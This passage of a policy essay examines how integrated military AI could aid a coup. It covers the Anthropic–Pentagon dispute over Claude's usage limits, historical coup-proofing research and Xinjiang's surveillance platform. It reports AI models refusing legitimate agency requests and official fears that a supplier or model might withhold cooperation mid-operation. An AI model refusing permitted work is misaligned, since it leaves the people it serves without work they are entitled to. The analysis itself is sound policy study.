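|---|---|---|
| Officials can run and change the code themselves | The vendor loses its leverage | The faction no longer needs the vendor's engineers |
| The contract forbids withdrawing the service | Operations continue during a dispute | The vendor breaks its contract if it stops a misuse |
| Officials can freeze an approved version | A hidden update cannot take effect | The faction can block a repair to a version it has altered |
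| A replacement vendor is ready | A refusal causes less disruption | The faction can dismiss a vendor that refuses |
| An outside body can read the logs | Tampering by the vendor leaves evidence | Tampering by the faction leaves evidence too |

The first four remedies make it easier for the government to act without the vendor's consent. The protection lost depends on how likely the vendor was to refuse. If the vendor would have obeyed any signed instruction, removing its veto loses the country almost no protection.

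The evidence on whether a company would refuse to help with a coup is mixed. Google left Project Maven in 2018 after thousands of its employees protested, so refusal can begin with a company's staff. But those employees knew about the contract. An instruction to change accounts on a classified network might reach only a handful of engineers with security clearances, who could not easily ask their colleagues for advice. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, warned in March 2026 that technology companies that "screw the military" could lead the government to nationalize their technology. His remark suggests that Palantir would be reluctant to refuse ordinary military work, but it is weak evidence of what its engineers would do if they recognized a coup.

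It also matters which officials receive the powers the vendor loses. The Washington Examiner piece would give them to the United States government, which includes the president, the program office, Congress and the courts. If the defense secretary alone can freeze the software or restore an old version, these powers protect the country from a defiant vendor but help a defense secretary who is part of the plot.

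## Can an AI supplier behind the layer still refuse?

Until 2026, the Maven Smart System (MSS) used Anthropic's Claude as its language model. When Anthropic refused to drop two limits on how the Pentagon could use Claude, the Pentagon kept MSS, ordered Claude's removal and excluded the company from defence contracts. The dispute is the best public evidence on whether a component supplier can stop an armed force from using AI in a particular way.

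### From partnership to exclusion

In November 2024 Palantir and Anthropic announced that they would bring Claude to US classified networks, where few other language models were available, according to CSIS. From March 2025 the Pentagon also had Claude Gov, a version for national security customers. Its terms allowed uses that the commercial terms did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

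Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) is the fullest public account of what followed. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon wanted to add Claude to GenAI.mil, its portal for AI tools, and asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On January 9, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every contract for AI services.

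Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on February 24 and gave him three days to accept. If Anthropic refused, Hegseth said, the Pentagon would designate it a supply-chain risk, a label it normally reserves for companies with ties to foreign adversaries. He also raised the possibility of using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply Claude without the restrictions. Lin later pointed out that these threats contradicted each other, because one treated Anthropic as a danger to national security and the other as essential to it.

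Amodei refused. On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and gave the Pentagon and others six months to phase it out. Hegseth signed the formal designation on March 3. Emil Michael, the undersecretary for research and engineering, then emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to an agreement, but they never reached one. On March 5 the Pentagon's chief information officer gave its components 180 days, until September 1, to remove Anthropic's products.

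### Who should set the limits

The government's main argument is about democratic authority. Voters can remove a president, and Congress can change the law on surveillance or weapons, but the public has no vote on Anthropic's terms of service. Few people would want an ammunition maker to decide which lawful wars their army may fight. According to MeriTalk, Todd Blanche, then acting attorney general, wrote that operational control belongs to the commander-in-chief and the Pentagon, "not a tech company".

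Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, makes a narrower version of this case for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank that supports the president's agenda. He accepts that a company may criticize the government and decline its business, but he objects when a supplier sells the military something critical to its missions and then reserves control over lawful uses of it.

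The government also had practical concerns. Michael told the court that, at a December 2025 meeting, Anthropic's leaders said the Pentagon would need to call the company in real time to get an exception to a restriction. An officer whose ship is under missile attack would not have time to make that call. Michael's memo recommending the designation also warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a war.

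Amodei agreed that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. He said Anthropic had never objected to a particular operation, and he repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier. He defended the weapons restriction by arguing that Claude was not reliable enough to kill without human supervision. A manufacturer can warn that its product isn't safe for a particular use without taking over military decisions.

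The surveillance restriction is harder to defend on that ground alone. Amodei argued that AI enables kinds of surveillance that existing law did not anticipate, and that Claude might collect more about Americans than its user intended. But Anthropic also called mass domestic surveillance a violation of fundamental rights, according to Harris and Cho's briefing for Congress, *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. That is a judgement about what the law should allow, so the government's objection is stronger. However, "any lawful use" protects the public only as well as the law does, and in a seizure of power the plotters may be the ones telling soldiers what is lawful.

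The Pentagon said it did not intend to use Claude for either purpose, according to NTD's *Federal Appeals Court Allows Pentagon to Designate Anthropic as a Supply-Chain Risk*, so the dispute was mostly about who could rule such uses out. In November, Michael described a much broader refusal, telling CNBC that Anthropic's terms barred battlefield management and weapons development, according to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Lin's account of the negotiations does not support this, since it records only two restrictions that Anthropic would not give up.

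### Two courts, two statutes

Hegseth had relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts. On August 27 Lin ruled that the designation under the first statute was unlawful. That law concerns sabotage by an adversary, and she found no evidence that Anthropic would sabotage its model. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism and had denied it a fair chance to respond. But she did not question the Pentagon's right to choose another supplier.

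On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the second statute, the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act. The law firm Steptoe's analysis, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), explains that the majority thought a reasonable fear that Claude might fail to cooperate during an operation was enough, even without malice. The dissenting judge would have required malicious intent under this statute too.

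On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, and MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* quotes their complaint that Hegseth announced his decision first and found the reasons afterwards. The government filed its opposition on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed three major pro-executive rulings since 2018. No decision was public by December 4, so the Pentagon's exclusion of Anthropic remained in force.

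### What a supplier can refuse after delivery

Anthropic's restrictions existed only in its contracts. According to evidence the government did not rebut, Anthropic could not see the Pentagon's prompts, or change or shut down a model already installed on the Pentagon's systems. Claude Gov gave prompts risk scores, but Anthropic could not read the scores, and the scoring software could not block anything. Anthropic therefore could not have known if a general had asked Claude Gov to locate opposition politicians at night.

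The government eventually dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate an installed model, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The appeals court relied instead on the company's role in training Claude and its theoretical ability to supply updates. In practice, each update to Claude is an entirely new model, which cloud providers and the Pentagon test before anyone uses it in operations. These tests might miss a hidden flaw, but they give the Pentagon a chance to keep the old version.

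A supplier can therefore refuse before it signs a contract or delivers the next model. In between, it has almost no control, and a refusal would have to come from the model itself. In 2025 a commercial version of Claude declined some requests from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Steptoe lists Claude's refusals at one agency among the evidence that persuaded the appeals court. A model that can refuse unlawful orders may also refuse lawful ones by mistake, so the Pentagon has good reason to want fewer refusals. No public test shows whether Claude Gov would help with a coup.

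### Replacing Claude in MSS

In March, Reuters reported that MSS used multiple prompts and workflows built with Anthropic's Claude Code, a programming tool. To replace the model in such software, engineers have to rewrite the prompts, test the results and get the new model approved for a classified network. A prompt that gets a short list of vehicles from one model may get three paragraphs of advice from another, which the next step in the workflow may not be able to process.

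In June the Pentagon was still testing models from OpenAI, Google and xAI on classified systems, according to Tech Times' *The Pentagon Is Racing to Replace Anthropic's Claude* (2026). Shortly after the September 1 deadline, the Pentagon's technology chief said that 90 per cent of its classified AI work had moved away from Anthropic (Constantin, 2026, *Top Pentagon official dismisses viral AI warning from an Anthropic researcher*), so some users appear to have missed the deadline.

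Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, said on October 11 that the Pentagon had already replaced Claude, with no effect on operations. *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI* (Stan, 2026) reports that he named models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, along with Nvidia's Nemotron, and said that people building AI applications choose among them. His list covered the Pentagon as a whole. Clubic's *Palantir affirme que le Pentagone n'utilise plus les modèles d'Anthropic* takes him to mean that MSS runs without Claude. That is probably right, but it is not public which of these models MSS now uses. Palantir also sells the ability to switch models, so it has an interest in saying the change went smoothly. Michael was more guarded on November 20, saying only that the Pentagon did not use Claude for "war activities", its supply chain or the purposes Anthropic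 had refused.

### How much leverage the supplier had

The difficulty of removing Claude gave Anthropic some leverage. Trump and Hegseth wanted to end the relationship at once but allowed up to six months. US forces used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited by Freedom Bunker. This leverage delayed Claude's removal but did not persuade the Pentagon to accept the two restrictions.

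A buyer will keep a supplier if removing it would cost more than the buyer would pay to escape its terms. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the Pentagon would pay $60 million to escape a restriction on a model. If removing the model would cost $100 million, the Pentagon keeps it and accepts the restriction. If a second model is already running on the same network, switching might cost only $10 million, and the Pentagon drops the first supplier. In the real dispute, officials accepted the high cost of removal over restrictions on two uses they said they didn't plan, so they evidently put a high value on denying any supplier a veto.

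They also tried to make the next removal easier. Michael said the Pentagon had been "single-threaded on one vendor" and could not easily turn on other models, because connecting them to classified systems takes so much work. He promised this would never happen again. Harris and Cho report that by May 1 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies on classified systems. Some of the eight may not supply a language model that could replace Claude. GenAI.mil also offers models from OpenAI, xAI and Google, but a model on that portal is not automatically available in MSS.

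The replacements have not clearly freed the Pentagon from restrictions. OpenAI says its Pentagon contracts rule out mass domestic surveillance, directing autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026). As written, these terms look at least as strict as what Anthropic wanted. It is unclear how they fit with Hegseth's order that every AI contract allow any lawful use. Amodei dismissed OpenAI's safeguards as "safety theater" in an internal memo obtained by the press, but he runs a competing company.

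Even if OpenAI's limits are firm, they bind only OpenAI's models. If one supplier's terms forbid a task, a user can give it to a model from another supplier whose terms allow it. Nemotron weakens suppliers' refusals further because Nvidia publishes its weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. The Pentagon can run its own copy, and Nvidia could not switch that copy off.

Having several independent suppliers, as Forethought's researchers proposed, still makes sense. If one company's model fails or turns out to contain a hidden flaw, the armed forces can use another. But they can just as easily do without a supplier that refuses on principle.

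The designation may also discourage other companies from refusing. The former officials argued that no company can keep a promise of safe development if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes may lead to a designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that Anthropic told one court it might lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. It nevertheless went public in November at a valuation of almost $2 trillion. A company with a large civilian business can evidently afford to refuse, but one that depends on defence contracts might not survive refusing.

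The government was willing to make an exception for another Anthropic model, Mythos, which it could not easily replace. Senior White House officials discussed working with Anthropic on it in April, weeks after the designation. In May, Michael called it "a separate national security moment" because it was good at finding and repairing software weaknesses. According to news reports cited in Judge Lin's order, the National Security Agency, which is part of the Pentagon, had begun deploying it.

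### Wei and Shu's replaceable models

*Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI* (Wei and Shu, 2026) proposes making replaceability a basic principle of military software. It defines decision sovereignty as a state's ability to keep control of six parts of an AI-supported decision. The table applies this list to Claude's place in MSS just before the dispute.

| Control | What it covers | Who appears to have held it |
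|---|---|---|
| Policy | Which AI outputs may inform which actions | The Pentagon, within Anthropic's two contractual limits |
| Routing | Which model gets a task, and what happens if it fails | Palantir's software, with few or no alternatives to Claude |
| Version | When to replace a model or return to an older one | Anthropic trained each version; the Pentagon tested and approved it |
| Constraint | What a model refuses, and when a case needs further review | Anthropic for the model's training; the Pentagon for its own review rules |
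| Audit | Records of what the model did and why | Not public, though Anthropic could not see the prompts |
| Action | Final approval of an operation | Military commanders and their staff |

Wei and Shu worry that a supplier can shape military decisions without intending to. It may change its policies, update a model in a way that alters the model's advice, or threaten to withdraw the model. Staff may also get used to what one model does well and stop asking for anything else.

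In Wei and Shu's design, commercial models only produce analysis. State-owned software converts each model's output into a common format, checks it against the state's rules and sends doubtful cases to a human reviewer. No output can start an attack without approval from an authorized person. The state also keeps the logs and can return to an earlier version. As a simple test, Wei and Shu suggest that buyers ask whether a mission could continue if one supplier changed its policy, withdrew or failed certification.

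Their paper is a conceptual preprint without experiments, and it does not disclose the internal methods of the design it promotes, the Energetic Paradigm. It therefore gives no evidence of how long a switch would take or how many errors the common format would introduce. As with open interfaces, systems using a common format could still interpret the same data differently.

The Pentagon has made only part of the change this proposal calls for. It can now choose among several models, but Palantir still owns the software that connects them. Some of the leverage a model supplier loses may go to the platform vendor, which would be much harder for other companies to replace.

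Like most remedies against a defiant vendor, Wei and Shu's design treats the state as a single actor. This is a weakness because a defence secretary who held all six controls could send a task to whichever model accepted it and then approve the result himself. The paper requires approval by designated people or institutions, which could include several independent ones, but it does not explain who would choose them or what would stop the secretary from replacing them.

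### When one refusal is enough

We can infer little from the number of AI suppliers about whether any of them can stop a misuse. Suppose each company has an independent 20 per cent chance of refusing a particular request. If any of them can do the whole job, the request fails only if all of them refuse. If each does a different, necessary part, one refusal is enough to stop it. The 20 per cent figure is invented, like those in the earlier model of commanders who might refuse.

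| Number of suppliers | Chance of stopping the request if any one can do the job | Chance if every one is necessary |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 4% | 36% |
| 4 | 0.2% | 59% |
| 8 | Less than 0.001% | 83% |

With eight suppliers, a refusal has almost no effect if they are interchangeable, but would probably stop the request if all of them are necessary. If the companies always made the same choice, for instance because they all feared a designation, both columns would stay at 20 per cent.

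Claude was never necessary in this sense. An analyst without a language model can still look at the images, and an artillery crew can still fire. A company that ran the only radio link to a group of armed drones would be in a much stronger position to refuse, as Starlink was with Ukraine's sea drones.

The time it takes to replace a supplier also matters. The Pentagon needed at least six months to move its classified work away from Claude, while a coup may be over in a weekend. A supplier that could withhold a necessary function for that weekend might stop the coup, even if the government could replace it months later. But the supplier would have to know what was happening and be able to cut off the service, and Anthropic could do neither once Claude was installed.

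Armed forces have strong reasons to avoid relying on a supplier they cannot replace. If a company can stop a coup by withholding its product, it can also stop a legitimate defence, and an enemy could do the same by bombing the company's factory or hacking its servers. As long as the Pentagon follows Michael's policy of never depending on one vendor, competition among AI companies will make its systems more reliable without giving any of them an effective veto.

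## What do past coups show about divided forces?

If armed forces can easily replace their AI suppliers, a divided force has to get most of its protection from its own armed bodies. Rulers have long used armed bodies to check one another, a practice called counterbalancing. Coups against these rulers succeed less often, though plotters do not seem to attempt them less often. Almost all of this evidence comes from forces in which people decided whether to obey.

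### Parallel armies in Iraq, Syria and Saudi Arabia

Plotters attempted 55 coups in Arab states between March 1949 and the end of 1980, and about half succeeded. Syria alone had fifteen successful coups between 1949 and 1970. Hafez al-Asad in Syria and Saddam Hussein in Iraq then each held power for decades, even after military defeats. *Coup-Proofing* (Quinlivan, 1999) explains how both men and the Saudi royal family made it hard for a small group to use one part of the state to seize the rest.

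The rulers' main tool was a parallel army. It had to be close to the capital and strong enough to fight any disloyal units there, but it did not have to be strong enough to win a civil war. Its soldiers usually had family, tribal or religious ties to the ruler. It reported to him directly, not through the defence ministry, so a general who controlled the ministry did not control the parallel army.

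Saudi Arabia bases its regular army near the borders and garrisons the National Guard between the army and the capital. The Guard recruits from tribes that stood by the kingdom's founder during a revolt in 1929. The Saudis also commonly restrict fuel for the air force's training flights, which limits the aircraft's range. This resembles partitioning by function, because a pilot who has an aircraft still depends on someone else for fuel. Most of the other divisions Quinlivan describes are between forces that can each fight alone.

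In June 1973, Nazim Kzar, who ran security for Iraq's ruling Baath Party, almost overthrew the government despite poor organization and little political support. Quinlivan attributes his near success to his position as the regime's only security chief. Iraq afterwards created several agencies with overlapping jobs, which watched the army and one another. Kzar's position resembled that of someone who controls a fusion layer, because reports of a plot would presumably have gone to him.

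A parallel army can also threaten the ruler who created it. Asad created the Defence Companies to protect key sites around Damascus and put his brother Rifaat in command. When Asad fell ill in late 1983, Rifaat had four brigades, the largest force in the city, and Asad began to suspect that his brother wanted to replace him. He brought in the Special Forces and part of an armoured division to reinforce the Republican Guard. The two sides faced each other for over a month, during which sheikhs from one Alawite community reportedly told their followers to leave the Defence Companies. Rifaat backed down after meeting his brother in person. The other forces had given Asad time, which the sheikhs could use to appeal to Rifaat's soldiers. If Rifaat had commanded robots, the sheikhs would have had far fewer people to appeal to.

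Parallel forces also make a plot harder to organize. An officer who expects to fight the guard will want several units on his side, and for each one he must have more conversations that the security services might discover. An orchestration layer could remove this obstacle. If units already carry out whatever tasks arrive through it, a plotter who controls the layer can add more units without approaching their officers.

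### What division cost in war

Parallel forces can be good units and still weaken the armed forces as a whole. Before the 1973 war with Israel, Egypt and Syria each received several hundred T-62 tanks from the Soviet Union. Egypt gave its tanks to the brigades that led the attack across the Suez Canal, whereas Syria gave its tanks to guard units and to divisions it held in reserve. The Syrian divisions that attacked first had surprise and a careful plan, but not the best tanks. On the third day, Syria sent the brigade-sized Republican Guards into a battle between divisions. The Guards seem to have lost many of their T-62s in an attack by just two battalions.

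According to Quinlivan, divided forces could fight well together when they had time to plan, trusted commanders and a pace their communications could support. Without those conditions, their prospects were poor. Iraq's Republican Guard and regular army, for example, cooperated in the main offensives at the end of the Iran–Iraq war. But the separation between forces could be extreme. Iraq's chief of staff later said that the Guard had invaded Kuwait in 1990 without his knowledge.

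CJADC2 is meant to reduce this kind of delay between forces. Joining their systems could restore some of the fighting power lost to separate chains of command, but it could also remove some of the protection against coups that those separate chains gave. A democracy that kept its forces divided would probably lose less fighting power than these cases suggest, because Asad and Saddam also chose officers for loyalty and kept some of their best equipment near the capital. A democracy could divide tasking authority without doing either.

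### De Bruin's cross-national evidence

Quinlivan chose three regimes that had survived, so his cases can't show how often the same methods failed. *The Myth of Coup-proofing*, an article on the Middle East and North Africa from 1950 to 2013, is less optimistic. It finds that coups became rarer, but the risk of a coup stayed high even for long-serving rulers.

In *Preventing Coups d'état*, De Bruin (2018) finds that coup attempts are less likely to succeed against rulers who counterbalance their armies. She tests this with data that follow many countries from year to year and with sixteen case studies. De Bruin (2021) describes a dataset of 375 security forces in 110 countries from 1960 to 2010, which records each force's command, staffing, equipment and deployment.

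This has two plausible explanations. Commanders of separate forces seldom meet, so they have trouble planning a coup together. A presidential guard also has a reason to fight, because a new government might disband it. In the sixteen cases, of which four were successful coups, De Bruin found much more evidence for the second explanation. This is somewhat reassuring about common software, because a guard that wants to survive still has that motive after it joins a shared network. If separation protected governments mainly by keeping commanders from talking to each other, connecting their systems would remove most of the benefit.

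Counterbalancing does not seem to deter coup attempts. An attempt becomes more likely in the year after a ruler creates a new force, perhaps because soldiers resent the rival. *#Reviewing How to Prevent Coups d’État*, The Strategy Bridge's review of De Bruin's 2020 book, notes that she cannot rule out that rulers who already face a high risk of a coup are the ones who create new forces. The increase appears after rulers create militias or intelligence services, but there is no statistically significant change after they create presidential guards or militarized police.

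Armed counterweights also make it more likely that a coup attempt will grow into a civil war. This risk applies to the parts of Forethought's scheme that give each commander a share of the fighting force, and less to partitioning by function, because the parts it creates cannot fight one another. Powell (2017) adds that the wider link between coup-proofing and civil conflict should depend on how much a ruler fears a coup, since a ruler who fears one will not want to send his guard away from the capital.

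The finding on coup success deserves moderate confidence. In a review published by PRIO, a peace research institute in Oslo, the reviewer wanted to see whether it held under other measures of counterbalancing. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) also find that the best way to prevent a coup depends on whether senior officers or lower-ranking combat officers are plotting it.

A more serious problem for the comparison is that parallel forces usually answer to the ruler, so at best they protect whoever holds office. A president who lost an election and refused to leave would command these forces as well as the army. Evidence about coups against rulers therefore gives little reason to expect parallel forces to stop him.

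### Why officers join the side they expect to win

*Seizing Power* (Singh, 2014) is the source of Davidson's account of coups, and supports it with data on 471 attempts between 1950 and 2000 and 300 hours of interviews with participants. Singh thinks most officers are playing what economists call a coordination game, in which each wants to end up on the same side as the others. He rejects the idea that coups are like battles, which the stronger side wins, or like elections, which the more popular side wins.

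For example, suppose an officer prefers the government. With invented numbers, she values supporting it at 10 if it wins, supporting the plotters at 6 if they win, and supporting the losing side at 0. If she thinks the government will win with probability p, she supports it only when

10p > 6(1 − p), so p > 0.375

She stays loyal if she thinks the government's chance of winning, p, is 0.6. If a broadcast convinces her that p is only 0.3, she joins the plotters, even though her political views haven't changed.

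Singh finds a strong correlation between a coup's success and the plotters' ability to make victory look inevitable. A 1967 attempt against Ghana's military government shows how this can work and where it can fail. The Strategy Bridge's *#Reviewing Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Beth Rabinowitz, describes the sequence:

1. The plotters gained control of the messages about what was happening.
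2. The resulting confusion discouraged senior officers from opposing them.
3. Mid-level officers loyal to the government confronted the plotters.
4. Those officers arrested them, and the coup collapsed.

Singh argues that the plot nearly succeeded because the plotters controlled information, while Rabinowitz objects that loyalty defeated it. Both interpretations fit the events, since the messages kept senior officers from acting but did not stop the officers who confronted the plotters in person. A plotter with a fusion layer could make such a confrontation harder by hiding his position or sending loyal units elsewhere.

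Seizing a few media channels may not be enough for a coup to succeed. In Turkey in 2016, plotters took over the state broadcaster, CNN Türk and a major newspaper. But they failed to kill President Erdoğan, who spoke to the nation through an aide's iPhone. Crowds surrounded the tanks, and all the major opposition parties denounced the coup. *The Not-So-Secret Ingredients of Military Coups* (Orbach, 2017) concludes that plotters can hardly hope to control every source of information in a modern country. Access to other sources should also help people inside an armed force, if they have phones and believe what they hear, but it would not help a drone that takes its tasks from a single military network.

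Plotters also have to guess what soldiers will do. During the failed Soviet coup of 1991, the generals had more force than Boris Yeltsin's supporters, but the supporters spread claims that soldiers were deserting the coup in large numbers. The generals became almost certain that their troops would disobey and cancelled an attack on the parliament.

Singh's theory probably gives too little weight to authority and belief. Orbach points out that most of Singh's case studies come from Ghana and that his data start in 1950. In Japan in 1936, rebel soldiers occupied much of central Tokyo, and some undecided officers seemed inclined to support them. Then the emperor ordered the army to suppress the revolt. Because officers regarded him as divine, even those who sympathized with the rebels could no longer support them.

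### From broadcasting to orchestration

Plotters who capture a radio station or a data fusion and orchestration layer can influence many units at once. Officers who hear a broadcast still decide what to do, but a layer with tasking authority may also start the action.

| | Captured radio station | Captured orchestration layer |
|---|---|---|
| Messages | The same claim to every listener | Different pictures and tasks for different units |
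| Effect on a unit | Changes what officers expect | Changes what they expect, and may also start a task |
| Ways to refuse | Officers ignore the message | Officers reject the task, or an endpoint check blocks it |
| What plotters can learn | Little until units respond | Possibly where units are and which have accepted tasks |
| Ways to reply | Another station, a phone call or a visit | The same for people; a machine needs a separate technical channel |

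Singh's findings about expectations apply most directly to a fusion layer that people read. A map falsely showing that most brigades have joined a coup could work like a false broadcast, and officers might trust it more because they use the map every day. Kzar's near-success in 1973 also suggests that no single person should control all the reports about possible plots. Shared software could give one person that control even if an armed force still had many separate intelligence agencies.

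The main protection De Bruin found depends on people choosing to resist a coup. A guard officer may resist to save his career, his unit or his life, but an autonomous weapon would refuse orders only if someone designed it to. A second robotic force under a different commander would therefore protect the government only if that commander could recognize a coup and give the robots orders without going through the captured orchestration layer.

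Singh's interviewees said that officers were reluctant to risk their men's lives in a lost cause, which helps explain why few coups become major battles. Still, *Will there be blood?* (De Bruin, 2019) reports that just under half of coup attempts involve deaths. A commander who risks only machines might fight for longer. That could help a loyal force resist, but it could also encourage a plotter to continue after human soldiers would have given up.

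Of the five conditions for controlling the parts through the layer, we can learn most from history about whether people comply and how long a plotter needs. None of the cases above involved a system that sends orders directly to machines and shows the plotter which ones have accepted. If the Soviet generals had been able to see in 1991 that enough weapons would obey, rumours of desertion might not have stopped them. Singh's data end in 2000 and De Bruin's in 2010, so we can't use either dataset to estimate how often such a coup would succeed.

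These cases also don't include a plotter who could show every unit a different false picture at once. Two colonels who compared their screens by phone might notice the deception, but only if they had a reason to call. People outside the network could also spread the truth, though perhaps too slowly. When Iraqis rebelled after the 1991 Gulf War, news of the uprising spread partly through travellers, and the revolt moved north at just over 100 kilometres a day at first. It took six days to get from Basra to Karbala, by which time a coup could be over.

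## What happens when domestic surveillance is joined this way?

Controlling a whole population takes more time and work than seizing a capital, because officials have to pick particular people out of millions, send someone to each of them and record the result. Joined records and a way to assign officers may help with this more than joined weapons would.

The best-documented example is the Integrated Joint Operations Platform (IJOP), a police system in Xinjiang, a region of north-western China where many Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims live. The US government has also been removing barriers between civilian databases since 2025, though for different stated purposes and under laws that people can enforce in court.

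### What the Xinjiang platform collects

Xinjiang's police began posting procurement notices for the platform in August 2016, according to Human Rights Watch's *China* (2018). The supplier belongs to China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned military contractor. Most of what outsiders know about how the platform works comes from Human Rights Watch's *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019). The report also traces the platform's design partly to Chinese military doctrine on linking sensors with commanders.

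Human Rights Watch obtained a copy of the phone app that officials use to communicate with the platform. Cure53, a security company in Berlin, reverse-engineered the app and recreated many of its screens. The investigators had no password and did not connect to the platform's servers, so they could see the app's instructions to officials but not how the central system chose people or how often it sent each kind of alert.

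The platform receives data from street cameras, checkpoints, entrances to housing compounds and devices that detect nearby phones and computers. It also seems to draw on records of parcel deliveries and electricity use. Officials add what they learn on home visits, including a person's height, blood type and political affiliation. The platform links all this to the person's national identity number.

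Much of the flagging seems to follow simple rules. For example, drivers have to swipe an identity card before buying petrol, and equipment at the entrance reads the number plate. If the buyer is not the car's registered owner, the platform alerts an official. The platform also flags people who leave their registered area without permission, stay abroad "too long" or are related to someone who has a new phone number. The app lists 36 types of people for special attention, including those who rarely use their front door and those who collect money for mosques "with enthusiasm".

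It is not clear how much of this requires AI. According to Inkyfada's *China Cables* (2019), James Mulvenon, an American specialist in Chinese government documents, calls the platform a "cybernetic brain" that replaces human judgement. Yang (2019) was more cautious in *The Role of AI in China's Crackdown on Uighurs*. AI helped to enter data, for instance through facial recognition, but Yang noted that evidence for a larger role was lacking. The app supports Yang's caution, since a rule about petrol needs only two matching records. But the investigators could not examine the central system, which may use more complex methods.

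### From an alert to an official at the door

The platform is also an orchestration layer, because it sends tasks to officials and collects their answers. The app calls these tasks "investigative missions". Human Rights Watch reconstructed one about electricity, which works roughly like this:

1. The platform sends an official the dates and meter readings of a household that has used an unusual amount of power.
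2. The official asks the household for an explanation.
3. He chooses a reason from a menu, such as new appliances, renovation work or "no explanation".
4. He records whether the police should investigate further and sends the form back.

Some alerts leave officers less room for judgement. When a checkpoint recognizes someone flagged by the platform, officers can receive instructions through the app to collect information, hold the person for interrogation or make an immediate arrest. One man, given the pseudonym Alim in the study, had moved around freely for a week after his release from detention when an alarm went off as he entered a shopping mall. Officers took him to a police station and advised him to avoid public places. When he said he had been able to go out before, they told him the list changed every day.

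The app also monitors the officials. It records their location when they submit information, and a screen titled "leader supervision" lets superiors follow their progress. Another, "my score", rates how well they complete their tasks. An official who quietly ignored a mission would therefore risk a poor score and perhaps detention, because the authorities also detained officials they considered disloyal during the campaign. Human Rights Watch notes that the danger was especially great for officials from ethnic minorities.

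This took a great deal of labour. From 2014 the authorities sent 200,000 officials from government offices and state companies to visit and monitor households. One official wrote that colleagues had worked so hard on the platform's tasks that their eyes were red. The large number of participants gave residents much less protection than it might have, because the software made it easier for superiors to notice when an official refused.

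### One week in June 2017

*Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 14*, a leaked document published in English by the Tunisian news site Inkyfada (2019), covers four prefectures in southern Xinjiang from June 19 to 25, 2017. The platform reported 24,412 "suspicious persons" to officials that week, or about 3,500 a day.

Officials sent 15,683 of them to "education and training", the government's term for what happened in the camps, and criminally detained another 706. They placed 2,096 under preventative surveillance and listed 5,508 as "temporarily unable to be detained". The last column below combines the two forms of detention.

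| Prefecture | People flagged | Sent to "education and training" | Criminally detained | Share detained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kashgar | 16,354 | 11,165 | None listed | 68% |
| Hotan | 3,282 | 2,475 | 542 | 92% |
| Kizilsu | 2,596 | 737 | 85 | 32% |
| Aksu | 2,380 | 1,306 | 79 | 58% |
| Total stated in the bulletin | 24,412 | 15,683 | 706 | 67% |

The prefectures' figures for people flagged add up to 24,612, which is 200 more than the reported total of 24,412, while the four outcomes add up to 23,993, which is 419 fewer. The list of people whom officials could not detain also gives two figures for Kashgar, one of which probably belongs to Kizilsu. These discrepancies are too small to change the main result, that officials detained about two-thirds of the people flagged that week.

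The share rises to about 90 per cent when counting the people officials could not yet detain. This fits the conclusion in The Irish Times' *China Cables* that the authorities thought almost everyone the system identified should be detained. The bulletin has no category for people whom officials investigated and cleared. Some of the 419 people unaccounted for may have been cleared, but they make up less than 2 per cent of the total, and the discrepancy may be an arithmetic error.

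The share detained ranged from 32 per cent in Kizilsu to 92 per cent in Hotan, so officials, or at least local conditions, did make some difference. According to the bulletin, some cases were hard to resolve because people had moved away, used phones registered to others or carried the identity documents of someone who had died. It also describes public employees and university students as "difficult to handle". Most of these problems involve finding or identifying people, and the bulletin does not mention officials who refused on principle.

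The region's security command responded by telling local leaders to supervise the work personally. It called people who were hard to check "risks within risks". Each person had one or more tags, and officials were to choose harsher measures for people whose tags had a greater combined weight. A public employee with no proven problem could instead give a written guarantee. Zhu Hailun, then the region's top security official, added a handwritten order to increase the "intensity of examinations" and report back. He also sent the *Integrated Joint Operation Platform Daily Essentials Bulletin No. 20* (Inkyfada, 2019) to local party secretaries for verification and investigation.

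The bulletin covers one week in four prefectures during an intense campaign, which is not enough to estimate how often a flag led to detention across Xinjiang. It also does not give the reason for each flag or establish how many of these people the police would have detained anyway. Human Rights Watch's *China* (2020) describes a leaked list of more than 2,000 detainees from Aksu who also seem to have been flagged by the platform and then evaluated by officials. The list makes the bulletin's account more credible, but it leaves out anyone the officials let go.

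### China's response

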